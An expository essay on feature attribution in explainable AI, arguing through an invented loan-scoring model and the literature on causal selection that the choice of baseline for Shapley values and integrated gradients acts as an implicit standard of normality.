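# Attribution baselines as implicit standards of normality

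## Attributions, baselines and the two senses of "normal"

Feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model. The model takes in several pieces of information about a case, called features, and computes a number from them, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. An attribution method then gives each feature a score, which is positive if the feature raised the number and negative if it lowered it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes a typical use, in which a lender's model decides on an applicant's loan and each attribution measures how much one feature influenced that decision.

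To produce such scores, a method has to compare the actual input with another input, called the baseline. Changing the baseline can completely change the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) liken the predictions for baseline inputs to the "normal outcomes" that people contrast with a surprising one. If that is right, whoever picks a baseline also picks a standard of normality, perhaps without noticing.

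### A loan application

Take an invented lender that scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 100 + income − 2 × debt ratio − 15 × late payments + 3 × years of credit history

Income is in thousands of dollars, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 105. One applicant earns 40,000 dollars a year, has a debt ratio of 35 percent, has made one late payment and has four years of credit history. The applicant's score is 100 + 40 − 70 − 15 + 12 = 67, so the lender refuses the loan.

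Although nothing about this model is hidden, the question "how much did income matter?" has no answer yet. The formula gives only a rate, one point for every thousand dollars. To turn that rate into an amount, we need a difference between two incomes. Compared with an otherwise identical applicant who earns 30,000 dollars, this applicant, who earns 40,000, gained ten points from income. Compared with one who earns 50,000, this applicant lost ten points, and compared with one who also earns 40,000, income made no difference. All three statements are true of the same person and the same formula, yet they differ on whether income helped or hurt.

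(The 40 in the sum above may look like a fourth answer, one that gets by without a comparison. It is really the difference from an applicant with no income.)

### What the baseline does

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a baseline input, as a list of numbers that each give one feature's contribution to the prediction. They use a baseline because when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly consider how things would have gone without it.

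Running a model "without" a feature is awkward. The loan formula needs a number in every slot, so income can't be left blank. The method therefore replaces an "absent" feature with its baseline value, which becomes the working definition of absence.

Some settings have an obvious baseline. For a network that recognises objects, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture, because the network's prediction there is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the whole prediction, and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline. Tabular data about people rarely have such a "neutral" reference point, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a medical model that has correctly learned that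 very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no importance, even though that level would be fatal.

Switching methods may not avoid the choice of a baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method whose scores add up to a total needs a baseline, whether explicit or implicit. Some methods fix it in their formulas, and others leave it to the user. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), who study explanations of weather and climate models in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, see an advantage in explicit baselines because they make clear which question the explanation answers.

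A baseline is also easy to confuse with a pass mark. The lender's pass mark of 105 is a score, whereas a baseline is a complete applicant, real or imaginary, with an income, a debt ratio, a payment record and a credit history. Many applicants would score exactly 105, and each would be a different baseline.

### Two ways to divide the difference

Attributions relative to a baseline explain the prediction for the actual input minus the prediction for the baseline. Two methods for dividing this difference among the features matter most below.

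The first is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Start with the baseline. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and after each switch note how far the prediction moved. The size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, so go through every possible order and take each feature's average. In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the actual input, $x'$ the baseline and $n$ the number of features. Write $z_S$ for the mixed input that has actual values for the features in the set $S$ and baseline values for the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

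$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f\left(z_{P\cup\{i\}}\right)-f\left(z_P\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order. The loan model has four features, so there are 24 orders.

Sarpong and Commey work through a small example in which the model multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the actual input is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), switching $x_1$ to its actual value first changes nothing, because 1 × 0 is still 0. Switching $x_2$ then moves the prediction from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order $x_1$ gets all the credit, so each feature averages one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its actual value, so switching it changes nothing in either order, and $x_2$ gets an attribution of 1. Both results are correct, because each explains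 how the prediction differs from the one at its own baseline.

In both cases the scores add up to the gap. They have to: in every order the switches start at the baseline's prediction and finish at the actual one, so the moves along the way must sum to the difference, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. This property is completeness (game theorists say "efficiency"):

$$\sum_i \phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

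The second method, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. It replaces the separate switches with a smooth journey. All the features move together in a straight line from baseline to actual input, and the method adds up the model's slope for each feature along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along this path, and the term in front is the feature's change from its baseline value to its actual value.

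Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input because the model's output may have levelled off by the time it reaches the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, which would suggest that the feature is irrelevant, although it moved the prediction from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients correctly gives the feature a score of 1. The slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is one half, which is multiplied by the distance of 2. Completeness holds for this method too. Since a computer can only approximate the integral, developers use completeness as a check. If the scores don't add up to the gap between the two predictions, they need more points along the line.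 The method requires a model with slopes, which rules out models made of decision trees.

The two methods can split the same gap differently. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the gap is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of it to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". The choice of method therefore matters too, but, as Higgs and colleagues note, the two methods explain the same gap when they share a baseline and differ in how they divide it between the features.

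For the loan model even that difference disappears. The score is a plain weighted sum, so switching a feature moves it by the same amount whatever the other features are doing, and the slope for each feature is the same everywhere. Both methods therefore reduce to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-x_i')$$

with $w_i$ the feature's weight in the formula (1 for income, −2 for the debt ratio, and so on). Any disagreement between two explanations of the refusal must then come from the baseline, which is why such a simple model is useful here.

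In simple and complicated models alike, a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of exactly zero. Switching it to its baseline value changes nothing, and integrated gradients multiplies its integral by the difference between the two values, which is zero. But a feature that differs from its baseline value can also get a score of zero. In the smaller-of-two-numbers example, the second feature was 3 away from its baseline value, and integrated gradients still gave it zero.

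A method can also use a background sample of many reference inputs. Merrick and Taly prove that when a method fills in absent features from such a sample, each feature's Shapley value is the average of its values against each member separately. Completeness then means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the sample.

None of these scores measures what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world. In the loan example, a raise would increase income and, with the same debts, lower the debt ratio too, so the applicant's score would go up by more than the income term alone implies.

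### Picking a cause

People face a similar choice whenever they explain an ordinary event. When someone lights a match and a fire starts, the fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the match. Yet people asked what caused the fire usually name the match and rarely mention the oxygen. Philosophers and psychologists use the term causal selection for singling out one or a few of an outcome's many causes. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, point out that people do this even when they know every relevant fact. Someone who understands combustion and agrees that oxygen contributed will still name the match as the cause.

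Perhaps oxygen drops out because its presence is normal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) develops this idea formally and observes that "normal" has two senses.

In one sense, "normal" means usual or frequent. This is a *statistical norm*, which one can find by counting. In the other sense, it means what ought to be the case by some rule, ideal or standard, which is a *prescriptive norm*. Examples include moral rules, laws and a company's policy that staff who miss work must bring a doctor's note. Halpern and Hitchcock also include standards of proper functioning. A heart or a car engine is supposed to work in a certain way, and one that doesn't falls short of a standard without any wrongdoing.

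The two senses of "normal" often coincide, but not always. If most of a lender's applicants have paid late at least once, a single late payment is statistically normal, but it is abnormal in the other sense because it breaks the borrower's agreement.

In everyday thinking, people mix the two senses of "normal". Halpern and Hitchcock recall that schools once made left-handed children write with their right hands, as though what most people do were a rule. The four studies in *Normality* found that people's idea of what is normal combines what they think is average with what they think is ideal. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, likewise treat the normality that guides causal selection as a combination of how far an event follows moral or conventional rules and how far people expected it.

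### The claim and the four baselines

The claim is that a baseline plays the same role in feature attribution as the normal case does when a person picks a cause. A person explaining a fire cites the match, which departs from an ordinary day, and passes over the oxygen, which doesn't. Likewise, a feature is cited when it differs from its baseline value and passed over when it doesn't. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero. It is still an open question whether the baselines used in practice correspond to anything a person would recognise as normal, and if so, in which of the two senses.

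Four kinds of baseline are common enough to test the claim on:

- A **zero baseline** sets every feature to zero. For the loan model that means an applicant with no income, no debt payments, no late payments and no credit history.
- An **average baseline** sets each feature to its mean over some set of people, which produces a single composite applicant who may not resemble anyone real.
- A **population-sampled baseline** is a background sample of whole cases from the population at large, such as everyone who applied last year.
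- A **group-specific baseline** is a background sample from a chosen part of the population, for instance only the applicants whom the lender approved.

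## The argument that a baseline is a standard of normality

The idea that people pick out abnormal causes is older than feature attribution, and much of it comes from law. Courts have to decide what caused a harm, but every harm depends on far more things than anyone would call its causes. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré addressed this problem in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, briefly summarizes their answer before arguing against it.

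The necessary conditions of a harm are those without which it wouldn't have happened. A house fire may need oxygen as well as an arsonist, and a car crash may need a running engine as well as failed brakes. People treat the oxygen and the engine as "mere conditions" rather than causes. Hart and Honoré's rule is that a necessary condition counts as a cause only if it is a voluntary human act or is abnormal. By "abnormal" they mean that it isn't part of the usual state or working of the thing in question.

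What is usual varies from place to place. Oxygen can explain a fire in a laboratory designed to keep oxygen out. What is usual also depends on who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips because he has the ulcer every day, while his doctor blames the ulcer because many people eat such meals and few of them have ulcers.

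Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, turned normality into a psychological mechanism. They proposed that people often judge an event by a standard that they form only after it happens. The event brings to mind similar past cases and imagined alternatives, and together these make up the norm. To measure how normal a value is, add up how strongly the recalled cases bring it to mind, then divide by the total for the value that comes to mind most. Suppose a loan officer reads an application and five earlier applicants come to mind equally strongly: three with no late payments, one with one and one with two. Having no late payments then has a normality of 1, and having one has a normality of one third. (The full model also spreads some weight to neighbouring values.)

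This affects how people ask for explanations. Someone who asks "why was John angry?" implies that it would have been normal for him not to be, and a listener who disagrees can reply "why not?". So for Kahneman and Miller, an explanation accounts for the contrast between what happened and "a more normal alternative". It can't cite a default value, which is roughly what people assume until they hear otherwise, but the cause it cites doesn't have to be rare. People explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or a woman, although such drivers are common. Kahneman and Miller suggest that the default driver is a middle-aged man. That default is a stereotype, and it doesn't fit either the statistical or the prescriptive sense of "normal" very well.

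*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposes that people find the cause of an effect by looking for an abnormal condition. This "abnormal conditions focus" model challenged the dominant view that people find causes by noticing what regularly occurs with an effect.

### How abnormality reached explainable AI

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) criticized researchers who built explanation methods for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. To give them a better basis, he surveyed more than 250 social science publications. Two of his main findings are relevant to baselines. People explain by contrast, asking why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the thing that didn't happen the foil. They also pick out only some of an event's causes, which is known as causal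 selection.

People choose which causes to cite in an explanation partly by how abnormal those causes are. Miller illustrates Hilton and Slugoski's model with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals explain the explosion better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles don't have faulty seals.

Another criterion is whether a cause differs between the fact and the foil. Miller names the philosopher J. L. Mackie as one of the earliest to argue for this. Mackie called the assumed background the "causal field". A cause makes a difference within the field, so nothing that belongs to the field itself can be the cause. Miller credits Germund Hesslow with the first crisp definition, in 1988. Hesslow treated the thing to be explained as a difference in some property between an object and some comparison objects, such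 as a spider having eight legs when a beetle does not. This very nearly describes feature attribution, with a loan applicant as the object, a baseline as the comparison object and a credit score as the property.

Merrick and Taly explicitly connect baselines to standards of normality, citing norm theory. They want the person asking for an explanation to deliberately choose reference inputs that fit the question. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that got an A− rather than with everything the software has graded.

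Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, go further and make normality a formal requirement, again citing Kahneman and Miller. Other things being equal, a feature that pushes the outcome up must score higher the more abnormal it is. Their method meets this requirement by drawing baseline values from the naturally occurring distribution. "Normal" therefore has only its statistical sense here, so the scores would not reflect a rule that most people break.

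### The argument step by step

Put together, these works suggest the following argument:

1. When people explain an event, they compare it with a normal case and cite something that departs from that case.
2. An attribution method compares a prediction with the baseline's prediction, and only features that depart from the baseline get a score.
3. So the baseline plays the same role in an attribution as the normal case does in an ordinary explanation.
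4. Whatever plays that role is a standard of normality.
5. So whoever chooses a baseline chooses a standard of normality.

The opening premise is well supported as a claim about what people tend to do. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes from work in experimental psychology that Hart and Honoré's principles of abnormality and choice are well-founded. But the tendency has exceptions. Lipton points out that old people often die of pneumonia, and pneumonia still explains why a particular old person died.

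Whether an event was a choice also affects whether people undo it in imagination. Miller describes a study about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Four events had delayed him, and only one, stopping at a bar for a drink, was his own decision. When participants had to undo one event, they overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, whether or not it was normal for him. An attribution method can't give decisions this priority, because a stop at a bar and a traffic jam are both just numbers in the model's input.

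The premise about attribution methods follows from simple arithmetic when there is one baseline, but it holds less strictly with a background sample. The five applicants whom the loan officer remembered average 0.6 late payments, and the invented lender deducts 15 points for each late payment. An applicant with no late payments therefore gets −15 × (0 − 0.6) = +9 points from this feature. The feature gets a nonzero score even though having no late payments is as normal as a value can be by Kahneman and Miller's measure.

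The two roles are very similar in one respect. Kahneman and Miller think that the norm for the outcome and the norm for the cause have to fit together. For example, the wife compares today with other days, so she cites something that was different today. A baseline guarantees this fit because the same reference case supplies both the expected prediction and the expected feature values. The roles differ in that people form a new norm for each event, whereas a developer may fix one baseline in advance and use it for every applicant. Merrick and Taly's advice to choose references for each question would bring attribution closer to what people do.

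The remaining premise is that whatever plays this role is a standard of normality. This is the weakest part of the argument, and there are two separate reasons to doubt it.

### Absence or normality

One reason is that Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, meant the baseline to represent absence rather than normality, as a black picture represents the absence of any object. Merrick and Taly describe this approach as seeking a neutral, "informationless" reference, and Taly was in a good position to know because he co-wrote both papers.

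The absence reading can also claim to match human explanation, because imagining how things would have gone without some factor is the test for a necessary condition. People consider normality only afterwards, when they separate causes from mere conditions. So an absence baseline corresponds to one stage of Hart and Honoré's account and a normal baseline to the next, and the two should disagree about anything that is necessary but normal, such as oxygen.

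They do. Take a model of fires that outputs 1 if there is both a spark and oxygen, and 0 otherwise. (This is the multiplication example from earlier, with names for the features.) The Shapley values for a fire depend on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | Spark | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: no spark, no oxygen | ½ | ½ |
| An ordinary house: no spark, oxygen | 1 | 0 |
| An oxygen-free laboratory where sparks are routine: spark, no oxygen | 0 | 1 |

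The lower two rows reproduce Hart and Honoré's judgments about the house and the laboratory. The top row reproduces only their list of necessary conditions. Lee and colleagues agree with the lower rows. They write that oxygen is technically a cause of a forest fire but is less important to mention than the lightning, because its absence is so improbable.

The readings also differ on when a baseline should change. If a baseline stands for absence, the same one can be used for everybody, and a feature's score shouldn't depend on how common the feature is. If it stands for the normal case, it has to change with the population and the person asking, and a feature that everyone shares should score zero. The readings give the same baseline for some features. Having no late payments is an absence, is what a borrower's agreement requires, and is usual in many groups of borrowers. Having no income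 is also an absence, but it is unusual among loan applicants.

I wouldn't expect one interpretation of the baseline to suit every purpose, and neither would most engineers. Someone who wants to know which pixels led a network to classify an image as a cat has no normal picture in mind, so a black baseline may work well.

A comparison with someone who has no income, no debts and no history doesn't help a refused loan applicant much. But someone checking whether a model relies on a feature has reason to prefer a baseline in which that feature is absent, since a normal baseline can hide the model's reliance on a feature that nearly everyone shares. A black picture can also serve as a baseline even though it is neither usual nor proper, so a baseline doesn't have to be a norm.

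### A foil need not be normal

The other reason for doubt applies even when the baseline is a realistic case. Lipton argues that the foil picks out the cause, and that abnormality has little to do with it. Suppose the plants in front of a house are doing badly while the ones at the back thrive. Steady light at the back explains the difference, although steady light isn't abnormal. On his account, the wife and the doctor in the parsnip example needn't disagree about what is normal. She wants to know why her husband is ill today rather than on other days, and the doctor wants to know why this man is ill when other people aren't.

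Kahneman and Miller would call both of those comparisons norms, so part of the dispute is about words. But the disagreement is substantive when the foil is plainly not normal. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. One answer is that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. Bombing North Korea was not the normal case, but the contrast still identifies a cause.

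Merrick and Taly's grading example has the same feature. An A− is the next grade up from a B+, which is what the student wants to know about, but it isn't more normal. Similarly, if we compare the refused loan applicant, who earns 40,000 dollars, with someone who earns 400,000, income scores −360. That correctly explains part of why this applicant scored lower than the other, but it doesn't establish what a normal income is.

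So the premise is false as it stands, but a weaker version, limited to comparisons that nobody spells out, may be true. Kahneman and Miller describe an experiment that asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession, for instance that people respect it, and the graduates more often mentioned themselves, for instance that they liked people. The difference disappeared when the question stated the comparison. Both groups mostly talked about nursing when asked why they chose it rather than another profession, and about themselves when asked why they chose it when most of their friends did not. Apparently, the two groups had assumed different comparisons when the question didn't state one.

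An attribution with no stated baseline invites the same confusion. If software reports "income: −10", the reader has to work out what the income is being compared with. If Kahneman and Miller are right, many readers will assume the comparison is with a normal applicant, whatever the developer intended. On this version of the argument, a baseline acts as a standard of normality only when readers don't know what it is, so labelling it clearly would make it just a comparison. Only experiments on readers can confirm this prediction.

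### What Shapley values compare

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that Shapley values supply the contrasts people want. When the baseline is the whole population, the scores explain why the model gave this prediction rather than the average one. But the average may be a prediction the model never gives. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves six applicants in ten, the average is 0.6. No applicant gets 0.6, so nobody who understands the system would expect it.

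The natural reply is to choose a better baseline. Comparing the refused applicant with one whom the lender approved makes the foil a real outcome. Kumar and colleagues accept that Merrick and Taly's approach gives this kind of contrast. They add that somebody still has to specify the references, and that the method runs the model on mixtures of two cases, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

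A chosen baseline also leaves their other complaint standing, which is that a Shapley value averages over many small contrasts when people care about particular ones. They borrow an example from Miller's survey. Either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow unusually long, but only at certain temperatures. The temperature is supposed to be the better explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Now take a beetle with one of the mutations, and use as the baseline a beetle with neither, living at an ordinary temperature. Shapley values give the temperature and the mutation half the credit each. (The preference for temperature is a philosophical judgment about the case, so it isn't strong evidence of what people would say.)

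A different baseline helps here too. If the reference beetle has the same mutation and differs only in temperature, the whole attribution goes to temperature. Averaging does no harm when the baseline differs from the input in only one respect, and it never matters in a model like the lender's, which adds up its features. The reply to Kumar and colleagues is therefore strongest when the baseline closely resembles the case. People already seem to choose their foils this way. Lipton observes that they tend to pick foils whose histories are similar to that of the fact they want to explain.

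### Causal judgments without selection

All of this concerns choosing among causes, but Woodward (2025), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that some correct causal judgments involve no such choice. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's rock caused the breakage and Billy's didn't, regardless of who throws rocks more often or has permission to. Woodward cites forthcoming experiments with simulated collisions, in which the frequency of each cause had no effect on such judgments.

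Attribution methods can go wrong here whatever the baseline. Suppose a model's only inputs are whether Suzy threw and whether Billy threw, and it outputs 1 if at least one of them did. Suzy and Billy each get an attribution of one half if neither throws in the baseline, and zero if either does. No standard of normality can fix this, because the features don't include the fact that matters, which is whose rock arrived first.

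Woodward's other example is a poison whose chance of killing someone who swallows it doesn't depend on how many other people swallow it. Suppose the predicted risk of death is 0.9 for a person who took the poison and zero for a person who didn't. For someone who took it, the poison's attribution is 0.9 against an absence baseline. It is 0.9 × (1 − q) against a background sample of the person's town, where q is the share of the town that took the poison. That comes to 0.81 if one person in ten took it, and 0.09 if nine in ten did.

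Neither score is mistaken, because they answer different questions, as different kinds of causal judgment do on Woodward's view. The absence baseline measures how much effect the poison has, while the town baseline measures how far the poison sets this person's risk apart from the neighbours' risk. The claim that a baseline works like a normal case is plausible for the town baseline, where the aim is to find what is notable about one person. But a low score against the town does not show that the poison has a small effect, since the poison would score zero for everyone if the whole town had taken it.

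## Zero and average baselines

Zero and average baselines each consist of a single reference input. With either one, a feature's attribution in the lender's formula is its weight times the difference between its actual and baseline values. A large attribution can come from a large weight, a value far from the baseline, or both.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the inputs' differences from the baseline affect their contributions more than the weights do. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. Each dollar in B adds almost ten times as much to the prediction as a dollar in A. But if someone puts 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B, then A contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars and B only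 10,000. Both contributions are relative to a baseline of investing nothing.

### The zero-difference rule

When a feature's actual value equals its baseline value, its attribution is zero regardless of its weight. Suppose the baseline applicant has made one late payment, just like the refused applicant. The attribution for late payments is then −15 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the lender raised the penalty from 15 points to 50, the refused applicant's score would drop from 67 to 32. The baseline applicant's score would drop by the same 35 points, so all four attributions would stay the same and nobody could detect the harsher penalty from them.

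The rule also applies beyond weighted sums to additive models, which have a separate curve for each feature and add up the curves' heights. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on all such models if the curves are differentiable. Each feature gets the height of its curve at the actual value minus the height at the baseline value, so a feature at its baseline value gets zero.

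A developer can deliberately choose a baseline that keeps a feature out of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant may want to hear only about things they can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero and is left out.

This baseline is helpful to an applicant who wants advice, but it would be a bad choice for a regulator because it would conceal any points the model deducted for age. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, warn that someone could manipulate a chart in favour of particular features by choosing the baseline.

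### Two explanations of the refusal

Suppose that the lender's average applicant earns 60,000 dollars, has a debt ratio of 30 percent, has made one late payment and has eight years of credit history. Here is the refusal explained against a zero baseline and against this average applicant:

| | Refused applicant | Zero baseline | Attribution against zero | Average applicant | Attribution against average |
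|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 0 | +40 | 60 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 0 | −70 | 30 | −10 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −15 | 1 | 0 |
| Years of history | 4 | 0 | +12 | 8 | −12 |
| Score, and sum of attributions | 67 | 100 | −33 | 109 | −42 |

With a zero baseline, debt is by far the biggest reason for the low score, and income is the applicant's greatest strength. With an average baseline, income becomes the biggest reason for the low score, credit history changes from a strength to a weakness, and the late payment no longer appears as a reason.

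The average column is much closer to what a loan officer might say. The average applicant scores 109 and gets the loan, so this column explains a difference between refusal and approval. The lender also refuses an applicant with no income, debts or history, who scores 100, so the zero column explains only why one refused applicant scored lower than another. Its attributions also depend on how the formula treats people with no income, whom the lender may never have seen.

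Higgs and colleagues describe the same contrast in work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a neural network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a zero baseline, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlight land and the midlatitude oceans. Both are correct, but only the second baseline is a climate the Earth has recently had.

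### Zero depends on the coding

Now suppose that the lender's database records credit history as "years short of 20" instead of years. Someone with four years of history has a 16 in this column. To keep every score the same, the lender rewrites the formula:

score = 160 + income − 2 × debt ratio − 15 × late payments − 3 × years short of 20

The refused applicant still scores 160 + 40 − 70 − 15 − 48 = 67. But against a zero baseline, credit history's attribution changes from +12 to −3 × (16 − 0) = −48, because a zero in this column now means 20 years of history. The average applicant is 12 years short of 20, so against the average, the attribution is still −3 × (16 − 12) = −12.

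This is a serious problem for the idea that zero represents what is normal, because a loan officer's sense of a normal credit history wouldn't change if someone reorganised the database.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with gender, in which the model's prediction is 10 points lower for men. With a zero baseline, a man's gender scores 0 if the data record men as 0, as if it had no effect, and −10 if they record men as 1. With a mean baseline from a population that is half male, it scores −5 either way.

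Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. One took pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the second network to cancel out the shift, so the two networks always gave the same answers. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline still produced different pictures of which pixels mattered. Zero is black in the original coding but white in the shifted one, so the white strokes of the digit got no credit in the second network. The pictures matched when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the data.

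Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to the images and again adjusted the network to cancel it out. Several methods, including integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline, now showed a cat as the explanation for the network's recognition of a digit. They note that normalizing the data could undo a particular shift like this one, but they don't regard normalization as a general solution.

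The attribution methods themselves may not be at fault. Sundararajan and Najmi require that a feature's attribution not depend on its zero point or units, so a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet this requirement, as long as the baseline is converted in the same way as the feature. In the lender's new database, "no credit history" is recorded as 20 rather than 0. With a baseline of 20, credit history scores −3 × (16 − 20) = +12, as it did originally. The cat would also vanish from the attributions if the same cat were added to the baseline image.

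The problem comes from defining the baseline as the number zero instead of describing a case. A developer who specifies "an applicant with no credit history" can recode the data without changing what the baseline means.

### When zero is a sensible reference

Zero can represent a normal case when developers standardize their data, as they often do, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes an all-zero baseline as standard practice and notes that it equals the average when the features are standardized. A zero baseline would then give the results in the right-hand column of the loan table, where income is the main reason for the refusal. Two developers could therefore both report using a zero baseline and still give the same applicant opposite accounts of whether income helped, if only one of them had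 standardized the data.

Zero can also be a normal value in raw data, such as the number of times a person has gone bankrupt in a population where most people never have.

A network that processes text turns each word into a list of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline for such networks, although it doesn't correspond to any word. They found that it works well, and their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. Here zero represents something like unimportance, rather than what is usual or proper.

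For many features, zero is an impossible or dangerous value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical medical model in which a patient with a fatal blood sugar level of zero gets a blood sugar score of zero. The same baseline also distorts the explanations for healthy patients. Suppose the model puts the risk of death at 90 percent for a blood sugar of zero and at 2 percent for a healthy level, with everything else equal. A healthy patient's blood sugar then scores −88 percentage points, which probably makes it the most prominent item in the explanation. This is the reverse of how people pick causes, since they cite abnormal values rather than ordinary ones.

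Black pixels pose the same problem for images. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a network correctly recognises a killer whale, but the black parts of the whale receive no attribution against a black baseline. Switching to another colour moves the problem to pixels of that colour, because any constant baseline makes its own value unimportant by definition, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. A completely black image is also a statistical outlier for most image networks, according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), so it poorly represents a normal picture.

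One defence is that the baseline is meant to represent missing information, which shouldn't get credit. This justifies giving no credit to a black background, but not to the whale's black skin, which helps make the whale recognisable.

A zero baseline also misses the effect of lacking something when a yes-or-no feature codes absence as 0. Suppose a lender records a 1 if an applicant has a guarantor and a 0 if not, and gives 20 points for having one. The feature can receive a positive attribution when an applicant has a guarantor, but its attribution is zero even for an applicant who was refused for lack of one.

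*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a way to avoid accidental matches by setting each baseline pixel to the permitted value furthest from its value in the actual image. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it no longer represents missing information. It isn't a normal case either, since it changes with every image and makes everything in that image look abnormal.

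### Methods with zero built in

Some methods don't require the user to choose a baseline. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope at the actual input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that this approximates how the output would change if the input became zero. The approximation is exact for a weighted sum but can be poor for other models. For example, input × gradient gives a score of 0 in the one-feature model whose output has levelled off, because the slope there is zero.

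The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neural network's prediction back through its layers to the input, also has an implicit zero reference. So does Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the output changes. Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods all give the same attributions for a linear model, as does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. For the refused applicant, they would all give +40, −70, −15 and +12.

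People who work with linear models often use a zero baseline without using any named method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that practitioners regularly debug predictions by multiplying the weights by the feature values. Chen and colleagues point out that this product relies on an unstated assumption that the alternative value is zero.

Higgs and colleagues illustrate this with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for chaotic motion. In the original units, input × gradient compares each state with one in which all three variables are zero, which the system never visits. Standardizing the variables changes the baseline to the average state.

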